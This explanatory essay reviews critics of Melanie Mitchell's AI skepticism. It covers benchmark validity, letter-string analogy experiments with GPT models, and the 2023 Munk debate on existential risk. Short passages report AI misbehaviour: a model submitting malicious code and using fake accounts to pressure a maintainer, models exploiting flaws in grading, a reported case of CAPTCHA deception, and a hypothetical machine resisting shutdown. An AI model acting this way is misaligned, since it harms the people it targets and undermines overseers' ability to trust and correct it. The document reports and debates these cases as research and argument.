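# Criticisms of Melanie Mitchell's AI skepticism, and the replies

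## What does Melanie Mitchell argue, and who objects?

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center for complex systems in New Mexico, and a prominent skeptic about how much today's AI understands. She received her doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1990 under Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. According to her curriculum vitae, her dissertation was on Copycat, a program that modeled how people make analogies, which means carrying an idea from a familiar case to an unfamiliar one. Copycat worked on letter-string puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqr change to?" Mitchell has since written a book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), a newsletter of the same name and, according to her website, seven columns for the journal *Science*. In much of her later writing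 on AI, she returns to the question of whether machines can make analogies.

Most of the dispute around Mitchell concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict the next word of text and usually trained further to converse, follow instructions or solve problems. Mitchell explains next-word training in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, using the unfinished sentence "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…" The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, which should be high for "deserved" and very low for "grapes". A separate program then adjusts the network's connection strengths, called parameters, to make the actual next word more probable, and the cycle repeats over a vast body of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters. Developers found that bigger models trained on more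 text produce much better language. "Scaling" means improving a model with more parameters, data and computation, in training or while it answers.

### What she claims

Mitchell makes several separate claims, and some of her sharpest critics accept one or more of them.

Her first claim is that these systems do not understand as people do. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) made this claim about deep neural networks in general, citing errors that no human would make. The 2026 essay applies it to LLMs and cites their "jagged intelligence", meaning excellent performance on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones. In one of its examples, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190,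 because the small kiwis still count, but every model they tested did substantially worse on problems like this than on the originals. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result can't settle much about the models of December 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, also supports Mitchell's point about uneven performance, although he thinks LLMs do learn about the world. He said in late 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

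Strange errors are good evidence that a machine works differently from a person, but weaker evidence about how much it can do. Mitchell mostly respects this distinction in her wording, writing that whatever internal models of the world LLMs may have "are not like ours".

Mitchell also thinks high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. By 2021 machines had already beaten the human score on a test called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and she pointed out that the name implied a much broader ability than the test measured. The essay in The Yale Review describes several ways a score can mislead. The training data may include the test items. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on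 later ones. A system may also find a shortcut. One network that classified skin lesions in 2018 was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture had a ruler in it, because pictures of malignant lesions often did. An accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether the system would do as well if someone reworded the questions, a property that researchers call robustness. Exams written for people, such as the bar exam, are based on the assumption that the candidate hasn't memorized large parts of the internet.

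Her remedy is the control experiment, which she thinks computer scientists rarely learn to design. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview recorded in July, she describes an AI system that answered questions about diagrams in scientific papers and could still answer them when researchers removed the diagrams. She compares such cases to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that tapped out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading the questioner's face, because the horse failed when it couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Many AI researchers share her worry about benchmarks, which is probably the easiest of her claims to accept.

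Mitchell bases her case about AI forecasts on past forecasts that failed. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, said in 1960 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars on the road in a year. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them within five years, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Mitchell thinks the radiology forecast went wrong because it treated a job as a set of separate tasks. She calls this the "tyranny of tasks", a phrase from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. A system can beat doctors at reading a set of scans and still be unable to do the rest of a radiologist's job.

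That record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weak reason to think human-level AI is far off, since low expectations have also failed, including Mitchell's. When Quanta Magazine asked what had surprised her, she said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human-made language and images could bring AI to where it is now. One forecast listed in her 2026 essay is still open. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do, so the forecast runs until January 2027.

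Why do experts keep being too optimistic? The 2021 paper blames four fallacies, which are assumptions that Mitchell finds in the way researchers, journalists and the public talk about AI:

- Narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that a machine's success at chess or question-answering is a first step toward general intelligence.
- Things that people find easy are easy for machines and things that people find hard are hard for them, although machines mastered Go while charades was still far beyond them.
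- Words such as "learn", "read" and "understand", which the computer scientist Drew McDermott called "wishful mnemonics", describe what a program really does.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so that engineers could reproduce it in a machine without a body, emotions or a social life.

The fallacy about the brain leads to Mitchell's most disputed claim, which is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, and imagines a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. Mitchell replied that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separate from emotion and culture. She thinks a machine clever enough to be dangerous would need the common sense that Bostrom's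 machine lacks. Her argument relies heavily on evidence about human minds, and AI safety writers doubt that this evidence applies to machines.

She has said much the same to wider audiences, including in a 2019 *New York Times* article headlined "We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'". In June 2023 she spoke in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Canada, against the proposition that AI research poses an existential threat, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a later commentary, quotes her as warning against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI". According to Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes*, she also argued in both her opening and closing statements that even discussing extinction was a dangerous distraction from present harms such as misinformation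 and bias.

### Her position in 2026

Mitchell has softened some of these views, or at least now states them more carefully. "There are die-hard AI haters, but I'm not one of them," she told Riley (2026) in March, in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*. She works in the field and finds it a remarkable way to study intelligence. Her worries go back to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who warned in the 1960s and 1970s that people would treat programs as human, trust them too much and give them control. She thinks science fiction has primed people to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they "perhaps" should. She also objects when well-known figures call AI systems devious or scheming, because politicians then base policy on those descriptions.

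Mitchell told Riley that she is agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body, as some researchers claim. She says only that having one makes learning more efficient. This is a weaker position than the 2021 paper suggests, with its pages of evidence that human thought depends on the body. The June essay again emphasizes embodiment, naming it, along with a sense of self and caring about consequences, as perhaps the most important difference between people and LLMs. The two statements are compatible, since a difference between people and machines need not be a requirement for intelligence, but someone who read only the essay could easily conclude that she thinks intelligence requires a body.

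In her Yale Review essay, Mitchell grants that AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and can replace human intelligence in some domains. She leans toward other scholars' view that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to writing, the printing press or the internet, and will transform society gradually. In her view, the choice of comparison affects how people want to regulate AI. Those who think of it as a tool may regulate it like medical devices or cars, while those who think of it as an agent that might go rogue will want stronger measures, such as limits on the computing power companies may use in training.

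She is also less categorical about understanding than her reputation suggests. When Quanta Magazine asked what would be evidence that an AI understands, she said there may be no single thing called real understanding, and mentioned a philosopher who had divided it into 25 types. Her recent work looks at several dimensions of understanding. For instance, a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked about it.

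The same interview discussed an AI solution to the unit distance problem, a long-open geometry question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The usual complaint about benchmarks, that models may have memorized the answers, has little force here because there was no published solution to memorize. Mitchell said that bringing together two unexpected ideas was creative, but she doubted how far the success would spread. She said the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion did not necessarily lead to progress in other fields, and mathematics might turn out the same way. She also said she didn't know whether she would go into AI research today, when AI may soon be doing that research itself.

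### Who objects

The critics fall into three loose groups, according to what they dispute.

AI safety writers dispute her dismissal of existential risk. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, accuses her of "arrogant dismissiveness" toward scientists who fear AI and says she seemed unfamiliar with standard ideas in the field. Von Wendt, who does public outreach on AI safety, calls his own summary "heavily biased". Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible future brain-like AI, is more patient with her and tries to identify the beliefs behind the disagreement.

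Other critics, the cognitive scientists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, dispute her experiments. They find that LLMs can reason by analogy, based partly on tests with letter-string puzzles derived from the ones Copycat worked on. Analogy is Mitchell's specialty, so this objection is the closest to her own research.

Believers in scaling think Mitchell underrates what more computation and data can do. One of them answered her 2021 paper fallacy by fallacy in *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety writers publish. The reviewer agrees that people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines, but thinks AI researchers learned this long ago. The reviewer estimates that GPT-3 was already much closer to general intelligence than a chess program. The reviewer also argues that if the body does contribute to thinking, this might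 raise the computation a machine needs by a factor of 2, 10 or 100, but engineers would get there anyway. This reply treats the body as a source of extra processing power, whereas Mitchell's point was more about where concepts come from, and extra processing power would not supply them.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a broader argument for scaling, addressed to everyone who expects that AI will need a fundamentally new method. It argues that LLMs still improve with scale, and that if somebody invented a new method in 2030, the leading companies could quickly give it enormous computing power.

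These groups overlap rather than form two sides. The LessWrong reviewer believes in scaling and takes the dangers of AI seriously. Yann LeCun, the neural network pioneer who argued alongside Mitchell in the Munk Debate, agrees with her that language alone will not produce humanlike intelligence. But LeCun thinks superintelligence is possible and expects people to keep it under control, whereas von Wendt understood Mitchell to be ruling out superintelligence for the foreseeable future.

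Byrnes is the hardest to place in one camp. He shares Mitchell's view that LLMs are a dead end, but he still puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10 percent, because LLMs are only one line of AI research among many. Proof that LLMs are a dead end would therefore leave him about as worried as he is now. In a June 2026 note added to his *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), he compares LLMs to chess engines, much as Mitchell did a month later. Each new version of the engine Stockfish easily beats the last, but none will take over the world. LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter more.

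## Did she answer the case for existential risk?

Mitchell disagreed with AI safety researchers before the Munk Debate. In a 2019 *New York Times* article, she disagreed with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose book *Human Compatible* is about keeping AI under human control. She and Russell debated on the Munk Debates podcast in early 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), the motion was that the pursuit of "true AI" is among the greatest existential risks people now face.

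Russell worries about machines that pursue a fixed objective and ignore everything else. According to CCC Blog's account of the disagreement, he compares the problem to that of King Midas, who got what he asked for and turned his food and family into gold. Mitchell replied that superintelligence was not a short-term risk because "we are far from reaching that stage" and seventy years of research had shown that AI was much harder than people thought.

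Mitchell also argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. The LessWrong post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* recounts this argument and suggests that the two were using "intelligence" to mean different things. Russell meant the ability to steer the future toward many different goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly and helpful. Accepting Mitchell's definition doesn't remove the danger, because Russell was worried about a machine that has the power he described but lacks the good sense she requires.

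### The debate in Toronto

The better-known debate took place on 22 June 2023 at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto, on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, for the motion, and Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, against it.

Tegmark told The Hub, a Canadian outlet that interviewed all four speakers beforehand, that AI could wipe people out in three ways. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours. A person who wants to kill might use an obedient AI to do it. Or companies, armies and governments might hand their decisions to AI one by one, because those that refuse lose to competitors, until people are no longer in control or needed.

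Mitchell answered each of these in her own interview. On rogue AI, she said that "we know that these systems have no agency of their own" and that they "don't want anything". She called the bad actor "the only plausible" case, but doubted that AI would give anyone a new and uniquely powerful way to destroy humanity, since any such attack would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. According to Video Highlight's summary of the debate recording, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, she added on stage that terrorists can already find out online how to make weapons. As for people gradually handing over control, she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough for that in the near future, though she said there was no way she could answer a question about AI in 500 years.

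Her point about agency was a fair description of the chatbots of 2023. But the motion was about research and development, so it also covered future systems, and many researchers were already trying to build systems that act on their own.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, while 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the moderator asked for a show of hands and promised ticket holders a ballot by email. Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* first reported 61% in favor afterwards, a figure he had seen at the end of the video, but the organizers later published a tally of 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for Mitchell and LeCun.

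The result was a win under the rules, but it shows very little about who argued better. Nobody has said how many people returned the email ballot. Even if everyone did, the side that starts with more supporters has more people who can switch away from it. If one person in ten on each side had switched, support would have fallen from 67% to about 64%, the published result, with the two teams equally persuasive. The organizers wrote in a notice (Munk Debates, 2023) that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, but that doesn't follow from the tally. Three points is the net change, and many more people could have switched in both directions.

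The motion was loose enough for the teams to argue about different claims. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent", which is a very low bar. LeCun called the risk "negligible", and both claims could be true.

### Was "ungrounded" an argument?

Von Wendt mainly complains that Mitchell called the fears of Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton ungrounded without supporting the claim. Taken literally, that is unfair, because she did give arguments, even if von Wendt thinks they are weak. She pointed to failed predictions of superintelligence from the 1950s and 1960s, the ways human intelligence depends on human needs and social life, and the resilience of complex societies.

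However, these arguments are better arguments about timing than about safety. A long run of false alarms is some reason to doubt the next one, but inventions that eventually work often follow many failures too. One commenter on von Wendt's post suggested a reply that Tegmark or Bengio could have made: "Sci-fi risks? You mean, like, nuclear weapons in the 1930s?"

In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes argues that nobody should be 99% sure that AI is more than 30 years away from some ability, or 99% sure that it isn't. Thirty years before the debate, people bragged about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. Byrnes agrees with Mitchell that LLMs lack something essential, but he points out that other researchers are already working on the usual candidates for what is missing, such as causal reasoning (Judea Pearl) and intuitive physics (Josh Tenenbaum). He also thinks 30 years falls within the "foreseeable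 future", since governments plan for the climate of 2053 and beyond.

Mitchell never gave the figures of 99% or 30 years. Byrnes himself notes that she put no number on the foreseeable future, so he is partly arguing against a position he had to supply for her. Still, her case seems to depend on something like that position. If she thought there was a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2053, she could hardly call it unfounded speculation to ask whether people would survive it.

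Her 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, contains an answer of sorts, written before either post. "Alignment" is the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. Mitchell quotes Russell's view that the right time to start worrying depends partly on how long a solution will take. She replies that nobody can define the problem without a better theory of intelligence and of how separable it is from the rest of our lives. That is a good reason to study intelligence, and perhaps to expect little from alignment research in the meantime, but it doesn't justify ruling the problem out, since that would also require understanding it better.

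Byrnes also objects to Mitchell's standard of evidence, because he took her to be asking for a mathematical model that data had already validated. He asks readers to imagine astronomers seeing a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth, closer each year. No tested model gives the probability that the aliens will wipe us out, yet "obviously negligible" would clearly be the wrong answer. Someone might build a model from the history of species on Earth driving each other extinct, but Byrnes thinks the same model would then apply to advanced AI, which would have a lot in common with a new intelligent species.

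Byrnes may be attributing a stricter standard to Mitchell than the one she stated. In the summary of the recording, she asks for scientific evidence and empirical data, which is much broader than validated models. The alien example also assumes what Mitchell disputes, because the astronomers can see the ships, and she would say that nobody has seen a superintelligence approaching. The example does show that a risk can be real before anyone can calculate it, but whether there is evidence of an approaching superintelligence depends on how one interprets the progress of AI.

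### Would a superintelligent machine care what we meant?

In her opening statement, Mitchell discussed a scenario in which people ask an AI to fix climate change and it decides to eliminate humans because they are the source of the carbon emissions. She called this "the fallacy of dumb superintelligence". The LessWrong post *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her as saying it is a mistake to imagine a machine "smarter than humans in all respects" that still doesn't understand why people made the request.

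Her critics mostly agree that such a machine would understand human values, but they deny that it would therefore care about them. Byrnes says "common sense" includes both knowledge of how things are, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and knowledge of how people ought to behave, such as that it's bad to murder your friend and take his stuff. High-functioning sociopaths know the rule about murder, but it doesn't motivate them. Byrnes expects AI to turn out like that too unless researchers find new ways to prevent it.

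Von Wendt gave a more ordinary example in the comments under his post. Evolution gave people a sex drive because it led to children. People now know this and use contraception anyway, because learning what a drive was "for" doesn't change what they want. Similarly, an AI might work out exactly what its makers had hoped to teach it and still pursue the goals its training actually gave it.

These examples rest on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. AI safety writers usually pair it with instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better if it survives, improves itself and acquires resources. Bostrom's paperclip machine would therefore have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it felt no hostility toward them.

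Von Wendt wrote that neither Mitchell nor LeCun seemed very familiar with these ideas. He was wrong about Mitchell, who had named and explained both in her Quanta essay six months before the debate, quoting Bostrom on the orthogonality thesis. She then argued against the view of intelligence behind them, on much the same grounds as in her 2021 paper. She thought it much more likely that a generally intelligent AI's goals would develop through "its own social and cultural upbringing" than that engineers could simply insert them.

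Mitchell knows the orthogonality thesis but misstates it. A LessWrong post about her essay *What does it mean to align AI with human values* credits her with a decent grasp of the problem but lists some "weird misunderstandings". One example is a passage where she says that, in keeping with the orthogonality thesis, the machine has no goals of its own and waits for people to insert some. The thesis is only that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, and it doesn't cover where those goals come from.

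Her alternative is not very comforting either. If an AI picks up its goals from its upbringing, nobody has chosen those goals, and an upbringing can go wrong. Plenty of intelligent people raised in a normal human culture have wanted terrible things. So even if Mitchell is right that intelligence and values develop together, the values might not be good.

Other forum users found a gap in the critics' case. One commenter on von Wendt's post accepted the orthogonality thesis but called it "very, very little evidence for or against AI risk". The thesis shows that a brilliant machine with inhuman goals is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. It would still be true if engineers found it fairly easy to give machines decent goals, as LeCun expects. Another commenter said the thesis would imply danger only if developers took a "random potshot" at the space of all possible minds, most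 of which are strange and unfriendly. Developers do not and could not choose from that space at random.

Von Wendt agreed that nothing about existential risk follows from the thesis alone. He used it only to rebut the claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be good for us because of its intelligence. To show that the danger was likely, he turned to a different argument of Russell's. If people leave something they care about out of a machine's objective, the machine will often push that thing to an extreme to score better on the rest. He therefore thought it was hard to aim an AI at a good future, because nobody can describe such a future precisely.

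The difficulty of alignment depends partly on whether an AI's understanding can help, and *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* gives Mitchell some credit on this point. Early writers on AI safety assumed that a machine might become vastly more capable almost overnight, so its makers would have to set its goals before it understood anything. Today's networks learn more gradually, so developers can pause when a network has a useful grasp of human concepts but is not yet dangerous, and then train it to pursue some of those concepts. Companies already do something similar when they use people's ratings to train a chatbot toward the kinds of answers they prefer. A limited number of ratings can be effective because the network already represents much of what the good answers have in common. The post is therefore more optimistic about alignment than the early writers were, but it warns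 that the resulting goals fit human values only loosely and might not survive further learning or unfamiliar situations.

The critics are right about the logic. Mitchell's argument works against a machine that destroys humanity through a misunderstanding, the version in many popular accounts, but not against one that understands what people mean and has a different goal. How likely people are to build such a machine is a separate question, and none of the forum arguments comes close to providing a numerical estimate.

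### Is the subject a distraction?

Byrnes really dislikes Mitchell's argument that talk of extinction is a distraction from present harms. By the same logic, he says, climate change is a distraction from obesity, and obesity is a distraction from the attack on the US Capitol. He also thinks present and future problems overlap. Social media algorithms and out-of-control AI are both harder to deal with because nobody can easily inspect what a large network has learned.

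Byrnes's more serious objection is that the distraction argument assumes the motion is false. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, as he believes, it deserves attention even if other serious problems get less, but if the chance is "1-in-a-gazillion", nobody should bother with it. So people have to estimate the risk first, and calling it a distraction doesn't help them do that.

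As a reply to the motion, this seems to me decisive in everything but tone: the argument can't show that there is no threat.

It can still be a fair point about policy. Attention and political effort are limited, and Mitchell told The Hub that frightening people with extinction "could even wipe out some of its potential benefits for humanity". On stage she compared calls to halt AI with calls to halt vaccines because of unfounded fears. A false alarm would do harm, and a government has to weigh that harm even if the risk is not zero.

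People can also worry about both present harms and existential risk. One commenter on von Wendt's post thought Tegmark and Bengio should have agreed with Mitchell about present harms and then added, "smaller AIs—smaller problems, larger AIs—larger problems".

### Surveys, scheming and her defenders

Mitchell is at her best when she checks the evidence offered for the danger. In 2023 many people repeated the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. The claim came from a 2022 survey with 738 respondents. Mitchell examined it in her newsletter and was "not convinced".

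Later results partly support the claim that half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction. Katja Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, says she has led the survey four times. In the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded, so "half" is at the top of the range but not absurd. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the more basic question of whether guesses about the distant future are worth much at all. (The Mitchell it quotes is Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, whom forum commenters have confused with Melanie.) Melanie Mitchell disputes the grounds for researchers' beliefs, which even a perfect survey of those beliefs wouldn't test.

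She is just as wary of stories about scheming machines. *The New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be visually impaired. Mitchell told The Hub that she had looked into the story and found that GPT-4 couldn't hire anyone or even access the web. A person was typing everything in, and that person suggested using a worker from the site TaskRabbit. Mitchell thinks people naturally project goals and agency onto anything that talks to them. She returned to the subject in a July 2025 column for *Science* on why chatbots lie and in a reply that September to the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman.

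The CAPTCHA story shows why her skepticism is useful. If a person proposes the plan and carries out every step, the result is weak evidence of what the model would do alone. But the correction applies only to that case, and later tests need to be checked separately.

Some listeners also thought her side had argued better. One commenter told von Wendt that LeCun and Mitchell had made "the best points", that Tegmark had relied on straw men and appeals to authority, and that von Wendt's post made LessWrong look like an echo chamber. The commenter still moved somewhat toward Bengio's view, because they already knew and agreed with LeCun and Mitchell's points. In MLST's podcast episode *Munk debate on AI commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the panelists' arguments largely speculative. They complained in particular that Tegmark never gave a credible account of how AI would cause extinction.

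### Evidence from 2026

The argument about expert opinion continues. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Many people dismissed this as fear marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing. Mitchell had said something similar to The Hub in 2023, calling it "great marketing" to say that your AI could destroy humanity. Axios pointed out that Hinton and others had given estimates in the same range for years.

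A test in July 2026 bears more directly on whether a machine can understand and not care. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When researchers replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if they told it that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

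In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

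## Has she underestimated what larger language models can do?

The letter-string puzzles that Mitchell studied as a student are a good way to examine this charge. She made a prediction about them in 2020, and researchers have argued over the results since.

### "Copycat is toast"

In *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?* (2020), Mitchell says that OpenAI gave her access to GPT-3 and she immediately tried it on a few of the old puzzles. It "performed abysmally", and she "gleefully" posted the results on Twitter. Several people told her to put spaces between the letters. GPT-3 splits text into chunks that can contain several letters, so "abc" may have reached it as one unit. Mitchell joked that "Copycat is toast" when GPT-3 started getting the right answers with the spaces added.

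Some people took the joke seriously and cited her tweets as evidence that GPT-3 had humanlike abilities. So she ran a more careful test, giving GPT-3 each prompt five times because its answers varied. If abc changes to abd, most people change pqr to pqs, but GPT-3 couldn't do this kind of puzzle without a solved example. With one, it got a similar puzzle right all five times but failed on a longer string. It needed three examples of different lengths before it got a long string right every time.

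GPT-3 did surprisingly well on some harder puzzles. On every trial, it correctly extended s s t s t u, which contains the growing pattern s, st, stu, to s s t s t u v. But it never solved a puzzle in which the sizes of the letter groups, rather than the letters, formed the sequence.

Mitchell thought needing examples defeated the purpose, because people make analogies without first practicing on solved ones. She concluded that robust humanlike analogy would need "something quite different" from a statistical language model like GPT-3, though she called this an intuition.

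### Reasoning or memory?

Her objection about examples held for about two years. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter-string puzzles to 57 undergraduates and to a later version of GPT-3, which was given no solved examples. The puzzles involved six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled string. In harder versions, the solver had to apply the change to numbers, doubled letters or a reversed string. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', and it tended to struggle with the same kinds of puzzle.

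Skeptics suspected that GPT-3 had partly memorized the answers, since websites had discussed puzzles like these for years. A counterfactual task can test this by changing a convention that the model knows well. Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, where one example was arithmetic in base 9, in which 5 + 6 is written 12. A model that has learned a general method should do about as well on these tasks as on the ordinary versions. GPT-4 and the other models they tested mostly beat chance on the altered tasks but did worse than on the ordinary ones, which suggests that they relied at least partly on familiar conditions.

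The obvious convention to change for letter strings is the order of the alphabet. Damian Hodel and Jevin West of the University of Washington shuffled the alphabet to begin x y l k w b f z t n and end p d i c s e.

Now suppose b f z t changes to b f z n. What does p d i c change to? In this alphabet n comes right after t, so the change replaced the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who used the normal alphabet by mistake might say p d i d.

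Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 and 121 undergraduates on puzzles with this alphabet, using steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which don't require adding a letter that isn't already in the string. The students' scores stayed high, although Webb, who had seen the GPT-3 results before Hodel and West tested any people, had expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too.

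In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and compared three models with 136 people recruited online. Across all the alphabets, including the normal one, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-3.5 35.0% and GPT-4 45.2%. As more letters were moved, people's accuracy stayed about the same, while the models' accuracy fell.

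GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3, which counts against a simple belief that each model improves on the last. But the models were doing more than reciting, because reciting alone would not get nearly half of such puzzles right.

### Did GPT-4 only need help with counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the failures might show a problem with counting rather than with analogy. To solve a puzzle in a shuffled alphabet, they said, a model has to work out each letter's position, and language models are bad at counting.

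They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run its own code. In the puzzle above, the code would number the letters, so that b f z t becomes 6, 7, 8, 9 and changes to 6, 7, 8, 10. The target p d i c is 21, 22, 23, 24, which changes to 21, 22, 23, 25, and letter 25 is s. GPT-4 scored 21.7% without code, but with code it did about as well as people. When the researchers told the version with code not to use it, the score was 22.5%, so the improvement came from using code. Letting GPT-4 reason in words before answering also helped, but much less.

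In an April 2024 preprint by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 got nine of the ten puzzles in one set wrong, even though it could run code. It hadn't used the code to measure the step between letters, and wrongly assumed that the step was one letter instead of two. The preprint also reports almost the same results with a new alphabet, so GPT-4 probably hadn't memorized the puzzles.

This is good evidence that a system built around GPT-4 could solve the puzzles, but it doesn't show that a newer language model could solve them unaided. GPT-4 chose to number the letters without being told to, which is sensible problem-solving. But numbering the letters turns a strange puzzle into a familiar one, and the dispute is about unfamiliar puzzles. Webb and colleagues reply, correctly, that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones.

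Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that the puzzles don't require counting. You don't need to know that c is the 24th letter of a new alphabet to see that s comes next. They had also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 got the next letter right every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell think a solution that relies on arithmetic misses the point, because Mitchell and Hofstadter deliberately kept arithmetic out of the original puzzles.

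The comprehension check is a strong reply, but it tests only half of what the puzzle requires. A solver has to notice that n follows t before finding the letter that follows c. Webb and colleagues tested something closer to that first step by asking GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, for distances of up to two, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. So GPT-4 could find the next letter when asked, but often couldn't recognize the relation between two given letters. It is close to a matter of definition whether to call that bad counting or bad analogy, since seeing how two things are related is a large part of making an analogy.

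Lewis and Mitchell's other experiments are harder to explain by counting. They took grids of digits that Webb and colleagues had designed, in which the solver works out the pattern and fills in a blank. They moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random position, or replaced the digits with symbols. They also used 18 problems in which the solver reads a story and picks which of two others is more analogous to it. The table gives average accuracy for people and for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

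| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Digit grids, gap in the usual corner | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grids, gap moved | 77% | 48% |
| Grids with symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | 72% |

GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions, but moving the gap away from the end cut its score by 33 points. The reason may simply be that filling a gap at the end is easier for a program trained to continue text.

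In the same study, though, GPT-4 beat people on the ordinary grids, the symbol grids and the stories overall. People did better on letter strings, but their lead shrank as the puzzles got harder. When puzzles required three kinds of generalization at once, people solved only 26% of them and GPT-4 about 20%. Mitchell's experiments support her claim that these models were less robust than people, but they don't show that the models couldn't reason by analogy.

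### Old models and small kiwis

Believers in scaling often complain that the failures skeptics cite tend to disappear in later models, and that skeptics then find new ones. The complaint is about skeptics in general rather than Mitchell in particular. If this keeps happening, a list of failures is better evidence of what language models couldn't do when they were tested than of what they can never do.

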